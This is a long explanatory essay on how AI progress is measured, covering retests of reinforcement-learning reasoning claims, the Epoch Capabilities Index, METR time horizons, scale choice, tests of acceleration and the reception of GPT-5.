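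A real gain over a weak baseline may not carry over to a strong one, because the strong system may already have fixed the problem that the new method solves. Kharazmi and colleagues tested six techniques for diversifying search results on 71 existing search systems. A significant improvement to a weak system was a poor predictor of a technique's effect on a strong one, and some techniques made strong systems worse.

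These problems also occur outside search and recommendation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim's 2024 review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. The review found that 60 of them understated the performance of the standard methods.

### Reasoning models in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with smaller models trained on R1's output. Other groups soon reported that they had made small models much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested many of these claims in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025).

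They first ran nine models 20 times each to measure how much scores varied by chance, changing only the random seed used to select a model's words. The same model's score varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 questions, and by up to 13 points on a set of 40 questions from another competition. Different computer hardware could also shift scores by up to 8 points.

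The small number of questions explains much of this spread. On a 30-question test, each question is worth about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on a 500-question test. Suppose a model always solves six of the 30 questions, never solves 18, and has an even chance on each of the other six. It will average 30%, but a single run could score anywhere from 20% to 40%. If its developers ran it ten times and reported the best result, they would have about a 69% chance of reporting at least 36.7%, a gain of almost seven points from luck alone.

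Some of the original papers had relied on a single run, while DeepSeek had averaged over 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model ten times on the small exams and three times on the larger tests. They used the same software and type of hardware throughout, and chose the best settings for each model. The retest covered 17 models trained with reinforcement learning and six trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The table shows some of the average scores, each followed by the standard deviation across runs.

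| Model | Training being tested | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B** | None (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
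| **Qwen2.5 7B Instruct** | None (baseline) | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement in any of their three models. Of the nine models other groups had built from DeepSeek's smallest model, only DeepScaleR showed a solid gain across benchmarks. Two of the nine were unlikely to show one, because their developers had trained them mainly to give shorter answers.

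Hochlehnert and colleagues also counted STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, which may be too harsh. Its six-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error for averages of ten runs, a gap that random variation between runs would not easily produce. But its lead on the 2025 exam was only 1.7 points, so STILL-3 may have improved on the 30 questions in the 2024 exam without getting much better at competition mathematics in general.

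Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had received little or no post-training. It raised the MATH-500 score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B base model from 64.6% to 77.9% in one project and to 83.9% in another, Open Reasoner Zero. But Alibaba's post-trained version, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, already scored 77.1%. Open Reasoner Zero beat the Instruct version on five of the six benchmarks.

The gains from supervised fine-tuning held up best on retesting. OpenThinker, for instance, scored more than twice as high as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on both AIME exams. Models like this learn from the written reasoning of larger models, so their gains show that a small model can acquire abilities a stronger one already has. These gains are weaker evidence that the strongest models were improving.

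Some papers also reported starting scores that were too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found this problem in most of them. In one, researchers trained a mathematics model with random rewards and reported that its MATH-500 score rose 21.4 points from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same model at 64.3% before training. If the score after training was right, the gain was only about six points, and better instructions or settings might have produced that without training.

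On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* pointed out that Chandak and colleagues had not rerun the trained models, whose scores might also have risen by 15 points under a better test. Chandak's team replied that, as far as they knew, the original researchers had not released those models. The critique therefore left the claimed gains unproven but did not show that they were false.

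### Retests in 2026

*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was a larger experiment that tested 11 ways to choose or weight the material a model learns from during reinforcement learning. It trained a Qwen model 12 times with each method. Reinforcement learning without any of these methods raised the average score by 7.76 points, and none of the 11 reliably added to that gain.

Their results also show how easily a few lucky runs can make a method look best. After three runs, a method called topk led the four that select which answers to learn from, but after 12 it had fallen below ordinary training. The choice of benchmarks also affected the rankings. In a related comparison, methods that ranked high on mostly mathematical tests tended to rank low once the researchers included logic and gave each subject equal weight.

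Liang and colleagues published 95% intervals, which show how large a gain the main experiment might have missed. None of the 11 intervals extends above 1.6 points, so someone who needed a two-point gain could reject all of these methods for this model and training recipe. The researchers cautioned that they had not shown the methods to be equivalent to ordinary training, and that the methods might still help with longer training or different settings.

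Other retests from 2026 had mixed results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods it tested for reducing false statements, though three showed a trend similar to the original. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), Ellington, Wang and colleagues had a language model write simple alternatives to the deep-learning methods in 36 studies from leading science journals. The median alternative matched or beat the published method in 12 studies. In the other 24, the published method beat the median alternative, although the best alternative might have come closer.

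### From failed methods to a whole field

A well-run retest can show that certain methods did not beat a tuned baseline by a useful amount on certain tasks, but not that AI did not improve, because the baseline may itself be a large advance. DeepSeek's small models, for example, were only a few months old when Hochlehnert and colleagues used them as a baseline. Retests like theirs measure what other groups added to those models, not what DeepSeek achieved by building them.

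They also leave out the leading companies' best models, which outsiders can seldom retrain. Small tests can miss real efficiency gains too.

Even when a model has clearly improved, its developers may not have shown why. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download and found a gap between what the reports presented as new and what the developers had tested. The paper notes that an untested claim may still be true and does not dispute that the field has progressed.

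A sound criticism of published work can quickly become a poor guide to the field, as happened in search engine research. In December 2018, the search researcher Lin (2018) applied Armstrong and colleagues' complaint to neural networks. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) summarizes his evidence, two recent papers whose methods had beaten weak baselines but did no better than a well-tuned older technique. Lin withdrew his wider claim a year later, in an article that appeared online as *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). By then, language models based on Google's BERT had made search substantially better. BERT had come out in October 2018, two months before his original complaint.

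## Two charts that show the same models progressing differently

Search researchers could settle their argument because they agreed on the task and had years of scores for it. There is no agreed task for AI as a whole, so people who ask whether the field is improving often use measures that combine many tasks. Two of the best known come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

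OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. Between those two models, the index rose 17%, from 126 to 147, while the time horizon rose roughly 27-fold, from about 4 minutes to about 110. On a chart, the index forms a fairly straight line, while the time horizon in minutes stays near zero for years and then rises steeply. Someone who saw only one of these charts might call recent progress ordinary or explosive, depending on which one it was.

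### One score from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, and to follow progress past the point where any one benchmark saturates. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and it is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. The logistic function, σ, is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. The method resembles item response theory, with each benchmark treated as a single exam question.

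Dividing a score's log-odds by α converts it back to capability. The invented models on the nearly solved benchmark scored 90% and 95%, or log-odds of about 2.20 and 2.94. If α is 1, the new model is about 0.75 units more capable than the old one. If α is 3, the gap is only 0.25, because a small gain in capability raises the score a lot on a benchmark that steep. For comparison, Ho and colleagues placed GPT-5 at 0.56 units above GPT-4.5.

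Now suppose the new model scores 27% on a harder benchmark with a slope of 1, and a third model scores 50%. The third model is about 1.0 unit above the new one, and therefore about 1.7 units above the old one, although the old and third models never took the same test.

In practice nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so a program estimates them together with the capabilities by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

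The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. On the public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 17% rise from GPT-4 to o3 is meaningless because a different zero would have produced a different percentage.

The capabilities of record-setting models rose along a fairly straight line, even though the program did not use release dates. They rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the public index.

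A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an index score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra scored a record 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. The overall ranking of two models with close scores can therefore depend on the mix of benchmarks. The ranking is also uncertain because the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

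### Task length in human time

METR built its measure from software tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. Each task has clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. The tasks came from three collections described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*: short tasks from SWAA, harder software engineering tasks from HCAST, and machine learning research engineering tasks from RE-Bench.

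METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. Software engineers attempt it with the same instructions and scoring program as the AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt a task, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. One very slow person affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR could not get valid measurements, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

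Each model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more able model has a higher *a*, and *b* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half. The log-odds are zero there, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*).

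Suppose a model completes two-hour tasks half the time, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds are 1 to 1 at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 at half an hour. Odds of 4 to 1 mean success 80% of the time, so the model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour. It completes only 20% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon, which is always the shorter of the two, is more useful to someone who needs dependable work.

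A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take people two hours. METR ignores how long the model itself takes. The figure doesn't mean that the model can do half of all the work people do in two hours, and researchers dispute how well it carries over to real work.

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, estimated o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People often draw this trend on a logarithmic axis, where one minute and two minutes are as far apart as one hour and two hours. Steady doubling makes a straight line on this axis and a steepening curve on an ordinary one.

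### The same trend on two axes

The two measures agree better than the charts suggest. Ho and colleagues matched their capability estimates to METR's results for the same models and found this relationship, with the horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60. The formula converts this to a time horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to METR's figure of 4. Each added unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so a gain of 0.19 units doubles it. If a series of models gains 0.55 units a year, its progress looks steady on the index while its time horizon grows more than sevenfold each year. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so much of the contrast between the two charts comes from the units on the vertical axis.

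In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) concludes from this that both charts rank models reasonably well, but neither shows how large the gaps between models are. If so, whether progress counts as "slowing" or a "big leap" depends on the chosen scale.

The argument depends on the distinction in measurement theory between ordinal and interval scales. Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which each degree is the same difference in temperature. Calling one improvement in AI larger than another requires something like an interval scale, and Lewis thinks nobody has one for AI capability in general.

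This can make a large difference. Suppose a company releases one model a year, with 50% time horizons of one, two and four hours, and that, as before, the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles.

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | Speeding up |
| Number of doublings since the first model | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steady |
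| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 50% | 67% | 80% | Slowing down |

All three rows describe the same models doing the same tasks, but the table could support a headline about either slowing or accelerating progress.

Lewis accepts that the time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but doubts that capability grows in proportion to it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, the step between the two would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that absurd, and suggests that the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder. If it does, a model whose ability rises steadily will have a time horizon that rises exponentially.

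Some evidence supports this view. When people attempt the same task, their times tend to differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. METR also found that its own engineers finished some tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the people it had recruited to be timed. The length of a task therefore depends on the kind of worker doing it.

One objection to Lewis is that someone who pays by the hour may care more about hours than about ability in the abstract. Lewis partly agrees, and considers economic measures the least bad available.

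The steps on the index come from the logistic function, which Lewis calls the link function because it connects capability to scores. Psychologists sometimes use the bell curve for the same purpose. A gain from 90% to 95% represents 3.7 times as much capability as a gain from 50% to 55% with a logistic link, but 2.9 times as much with a bell-curve link. Both curves could fit the same data about equally well.

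Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the index, because a different reasonable curve would leave the broad trend much the same. Even replacing every index score with the model's rank would change little, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

### Statements that survive a change of scale

A change of scale preserves order if a model that scored higher before still scores higher afterwards. GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on the index, and it stays ahead after any such change. These changes also don't affect whether the strictest claim of no improvement is true, which is that no model released in a given period beat the earlier best. Apart from measurement error, one higher score refutes that claim on every such scale.

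Time lags between models also don't depend on the choice of scale. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 on the index in December 2024. About seven months later, in July 2025, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 145.3, making it the first open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to pass o1 in Epoch AI's data. If Epoch stretched or squeezed the scale without changing the order of the scores, the Qwen model would still have passed o1 in the same month. The intervals for the two scores overlap, so the lag is uncertain whichever of these scales is used.

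Claims about the size of gains, such as "twice as capable", "exponential" and "slower than last year", are less reliable because changing the scale can make them false. Comparisons still hold when one gain includes the other. For example, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-5 is larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on any scale that ranks GPT-3 lowest and GPT-5 highest.

Lewis concedes that people can also compare gaps when they are very unequal. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, even though democracy has no standard unit of measurement. In the same loose way, "big leap" can be a fair description of an AI model, but whether one year brought 20% more progress than another usually can't be settled without also choosing a unit.

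Buyers and researchers should therefore use practical terms to define the smallest gain that matters, and they should do so in advance. "Five index points" is a poor threshold because nobody knows what five points would change. "Finishes 80% of the jobs that now take our engineers an hour" is a better one, and whether a model meets it does not depend on the scale used.

### Whether prediction favors one scale

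Successful predictions about later models are evidence for a trend, because they could have failed. People sometimes cite them to defend the scale as well, but they don't establish how large each improvement is. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster can plot it as an exponential curve in hours or a straight line in doublings, and both plots give the same date for the first 100-hour horizon.

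*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of such a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a low estimate of 15 and a high estimate of 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours. By early March, METR had already estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. This counts against a claim that progress on METR's tasks had stalled, however one draws the axis.

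Researchers can learn more about the scale itself by predicting something other than the next point on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary with task length, fitted their curves to part of the data, and predicted successes and failures in the rest.

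The flexible curves predicted better. They were nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was not much harder for AI than a two-minute one. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in early 2025, so METR's chart probably makes the gains of that period look too large compared with later ones. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that time horizons had grown exponentially.

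Here prediction gave a reason to prefer one spacing over another, but only for a narrow purpose. Equal steps on the new scale represent equal changes in the log-odds of completing METR's software tasks. Lewis's objection still applies to anyone who treats those tasks as a proxy for general capability.

### A test of whether progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, used prediction to ask whether progress had recently become faster. The researchers examined four metrics:

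- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index they built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

They fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, meaning a constant pace, and another was a line that could bend once. A third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five allowed progress to keep speeding up, and the most extreme of these was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a particular date.

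A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so the researchers judged each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the scores of later models. They then added one more model and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to rely mainly on errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that splits one advance into many small releases can make progress look faster.

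Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. The pair of lines did best across those three, with reasoning models starting with a jump in performance and then improving about two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the accelerating curves did almost as well, so the results don't establish which shape the growth has. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% speedup in the index to April 2024 and a 40% speedup in METR's trend to October 2024.

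On WeirdML, the straight line predicted best, which means that models still improved, at a steady pace. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. The researchers suggested that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But they had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to be confident of detecting a change of pace.

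The researchers also warned against generalizing from the other three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up. The three metrics also overlap, since FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, feeds into both the ECI and the mathematics index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

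Lewis offers a rival explanation for the bend in 2024. Benchmark designers want to tell current models apart, so they write tests around what those models can nearly do. Around 2024 they produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, where reasoning models were strongest. The slopes of these benchmarks were also, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The new tests may have given the fastest-improving skills more weight in the index, which would make general progress seem to accelerate.

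METR's chart could have the same flaw. It combines the short SWAA tasks with the longer HCAST tasks, and small gains in accuracy on each step have a larger effect on long tasks. The trend steepened at about the time leading models moved from SWAA to HCAST. If Lewis is right, the two charts do not confirm each other, because both began to include harder reasoning tests when reasoning models arrived.

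Epoch's method cannot rule this out, because a distorted scale would distort the later scores too, and a curve that had captured the distortion would predict them well. The WeirdML result fits either explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, and companies had probably not trained for it. However, Nguyen and Fithian's easy stretch inflated METR's trend more before the bend than after it, which would have hidden some acceleration rather than created it. Lewis calls the evidence for the rival explanation far from conclusive.

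Neither explanation supports a claim that AI stopped improving in 2024. The dispute is over whether models began improving faster in general or mainly on the kinds of tests researchers had started to write.

### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. There were still few of these long tasks, and when METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

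The interval is so wide because estimating a model's horizon requires finding the task length at which it begins to fail. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, that length is near or beyond the longest task tested, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. Cotra adds that METR had to guess human times more often for long tasks, because paying several experts to spend days on the same job is expensive.

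On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on skills that could speed up AI research. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

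*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, which was the high estimate in Cotra's January forecast, but the comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks.

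The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in METR's human times would affect both. METR treats each time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or from a guess. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

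Suppose the people METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional would. Every horizon on the chart would then be twice as long as it should be, so a horizon shown as 20 hours should be 10. But a rise from 10 hours to 20 would become a rise from 5 to 10, which is still one doubling in the same number of months.

The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with task length. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, whose fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The chart would then understate the growth in time horizons. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR did this and asked METR for the data.

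Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

These results support Epoch's warning that the fast gains in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is hard to check, but they are a poor basis for claiming that models have not improved at such work. The count of useful designs would still be zero if the designs had improved but not enough to be useful. The comparison with people measures the models at only one date. To measure progress in judgment, METR would need to give older models the same arguments to grade, or repeat the test with later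 models.

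## GPT-5 in 2025 and the choice of baseline

Measuring a new model's progress requires choosing an older model to compare it with. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the company's chief executive compared it with a model from the previous year and described a major upgrade, while a prominent critic compared it with a model from the previous month and described a small step. Each could have supported that description with accurate figures.

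### The reception

HotHardware's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, A Smarter, Faster AI With A Unified Agent System* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as "a significant leap in intelligence" over all its previous models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, calling it "a major upgrade over GPT-4o" and a significant step toward artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024. Altman's comparison did not include o1 and o3, the company's first reasoning models, which came out after GPT-4o.

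In *GPT-5*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the new model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He judged it "barely better than last month's flavor of the month", meaning xAI's Grok 4, and worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. He contrasted this with GPT-4, which was widely seen as a radical advance over GPT-3. But GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, while GPT-5 came only one month after Grok 4.

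Many other people compared GPT-5 with what they had hoped for. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quotes an AI researcher who conceded that the model would be better than earlier ones but called it "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting". According to Marcus, a betting market's odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The drop shows how high expectations had been, but it is little evidence of how much better GPT-5 was than o3.

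Some of the coverage also asked whether progress was ending. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* asked whether AI had "just plateaued". Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, found GPT-5 marginally better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others, and wondered whether AI would improve much for a while. He also reported that more than 4,000 ChatGPT users had signed a petition to get GPT-4o back, which is evidence of their preferences but not of which model was more capable. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that progress had not hit a wall and that expectations had made it seem as if it had.

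### GPT-5 against five earlier models

GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares it with five earlier models, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026. The last column is based on a separate scale from Ho and colleagues, on which the best models gain 0.55 units a year. It converts each gap on that scale into months of typical progress.

| Earlier model | Time before GPT-5 | Index score | GPT-5's lead in points | Lead in months of typical progress |
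|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 month | 146.9 | 3.1 | 3 |
| o3 | 4 months | 147.1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5 months | 137.6 | 12.4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 15 months | 128.8 | 21.2 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 29 months | 126.2 | 23.8 | 23 |

GPT-5's lead over o3 is small but probably real, because the 90% interval for o3's score ends at 148.5. Its lead over o3-pro, a version of o3 that OpenAI released in June, is less certain, because o3-pro's score is 147.5 with an interval that extends to 151.3. Someone who said in August 2025 that GPT-5 had not clearly beaten OpenAI's best existing model would have been right on this evidence.

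Most of the improvement over GPT-4o also came before GPT-5. By April, o3 had already gained 18.3 of the 21.2 points. But someone who had used only GPT-4o got the whole improvement at once, because GPT-5 replaced it in every tier of ChatGPT. Wildeford made this point in the subtitle of *GPT-5*, "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people".

Even that may be generous, because the index score is for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. ChatGPT chose automatically how much reasoning to use, and many users complained about its choices. The setting can change the score a lot. GPT-5.5, a later model, scores 158.7, but its Instant version scores 143.6.

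The comparison with GPT-4.5 makes GPT-5's gain look larger for a different reason. GPT-5 is ahead by about a typical year's progress, even though the two models were released only five months apart. But GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and at release it was already five index points behind o1, so part of the apparent gain came from starting with a model that was not OpenAI's best.

A fair version of Marcus's comparison with GPT-4 would set the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 against the whole step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon rose 36-fold in the first step and 25-fold in the second. (The 25-fold figure uses a different estimate for GPT-4 than the 27-fold rise to o3 does.) These rises amount to 5.2 doublings in almost three years and 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one doubling about every six to seven months in both periods. People remember GPT-4 as a radical advance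 partly because they saw so little between it and GPT-3.

### How frequent releases shrink each step

Suppose the best available model improves by 14 index points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since September 2024. Each new best model would bring a 14-point jump if companies released one a year, but only about 1.9 points if they released one every seven weeks. The yearly pace is the same, but a reviewer who always compares the newest model with the one before it would see a large advance only on the yearly schedule.

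The actual schedule has moved from the first pattern toward the second. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

Judging each small step alone can be misleading, as the ten months after GPT-5 show. Seven models set new records, from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The largest single step was 3.2 points, hardly more than the gain from o3 to GPT-5. Each record-setter's 90% interval overlaps with the next one's, so a cautious reader could have doubted each improvement. Together they added 12.5 points, more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the lower end of Claude Fable 5's interval is more than nine points above GPT-5.

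Short comparisons can also miss progress when a company's next release is minor. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scores 149.6 on this index, no higher than the company's standard model three months earlier. GPT-5.2, released a month later, scores 153.3.

### Fixed dates and trends stated in advance

One remedy is to compare the best scores on the same date each year, regardless of the release schedule. On August 7, 2023, the best model in Epoch AI's data was GPT-4, at 126.2. On the same date in 2024, it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0; in 2025, GPT-5, at 150.0; and in 2026, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5.

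The yearly gains were therefore 3.8, 20.0 and 12.5 points. When many commentators asked whether progress was stalling, the year just ending had produced by far the largest gain of the three. GPT-5 itself contributed little to that gain, which would still have been 17.5 points if the comparison had ended one day earlier, with o3-pro in the lead. Lewis's warning about scales applies to the exact ratio between one year's gain and another's, but the 20.0-point gain would still be larger than the 3.8-point gain on most reasonable scales.

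The other remedy is to write down a trend before the new model appears and see whether the model falls above or below it. Epoch AI's current trend line for reasoning models is a poor test of GPT-5, because Epoch AI fitted it a year after GPT-5's release and included GPT-5 in the data. That line passes through 150.07 on the release date, almost exactly GPT-5's score. A straight line through only the five reasoning models that had set records before GPT-5 gives about 150.5 for the same date. GPT-5 scored half a point lower, well within the error of the scores.

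However, five models are limited evidence for a trend, and nobody could be sure in August 2025 which trend to use. Models without extended reasoning had improved by only about 6 points a year, and if that trend had continued, no model would have reached 150 until around the middle of 2027. GPT-5 was in line with the previous year's progress but came almost two years earlier than expected from the GPT-4-era trend.

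### An assessment that granted something to each side

Ryan Greenblatt used a longer baseline in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). He estimated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. The horizon grows about 6.5-fold in a year with a doubling time of 135 days, and about 3.3-fold with one of 210 days. Progress on METR's tasks had therefore sped up, contrary to claims that progress had stalled.

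But Greenblatt also found no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. The faster pace might have come from a single bump when o3 appeared, with ordinary progress since. He had thought eight-hour horizons were plausible by August, but actual horizons were much shorter. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

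A reader objected that this was a lot to conclude from one release, since OpenAI might have cared more about making the model cheap to run than about making it as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that he had changed his mind mostly because of the year as a whole. The objection still applies to anyone who treated GPT-5 as the best OpenAI could do.

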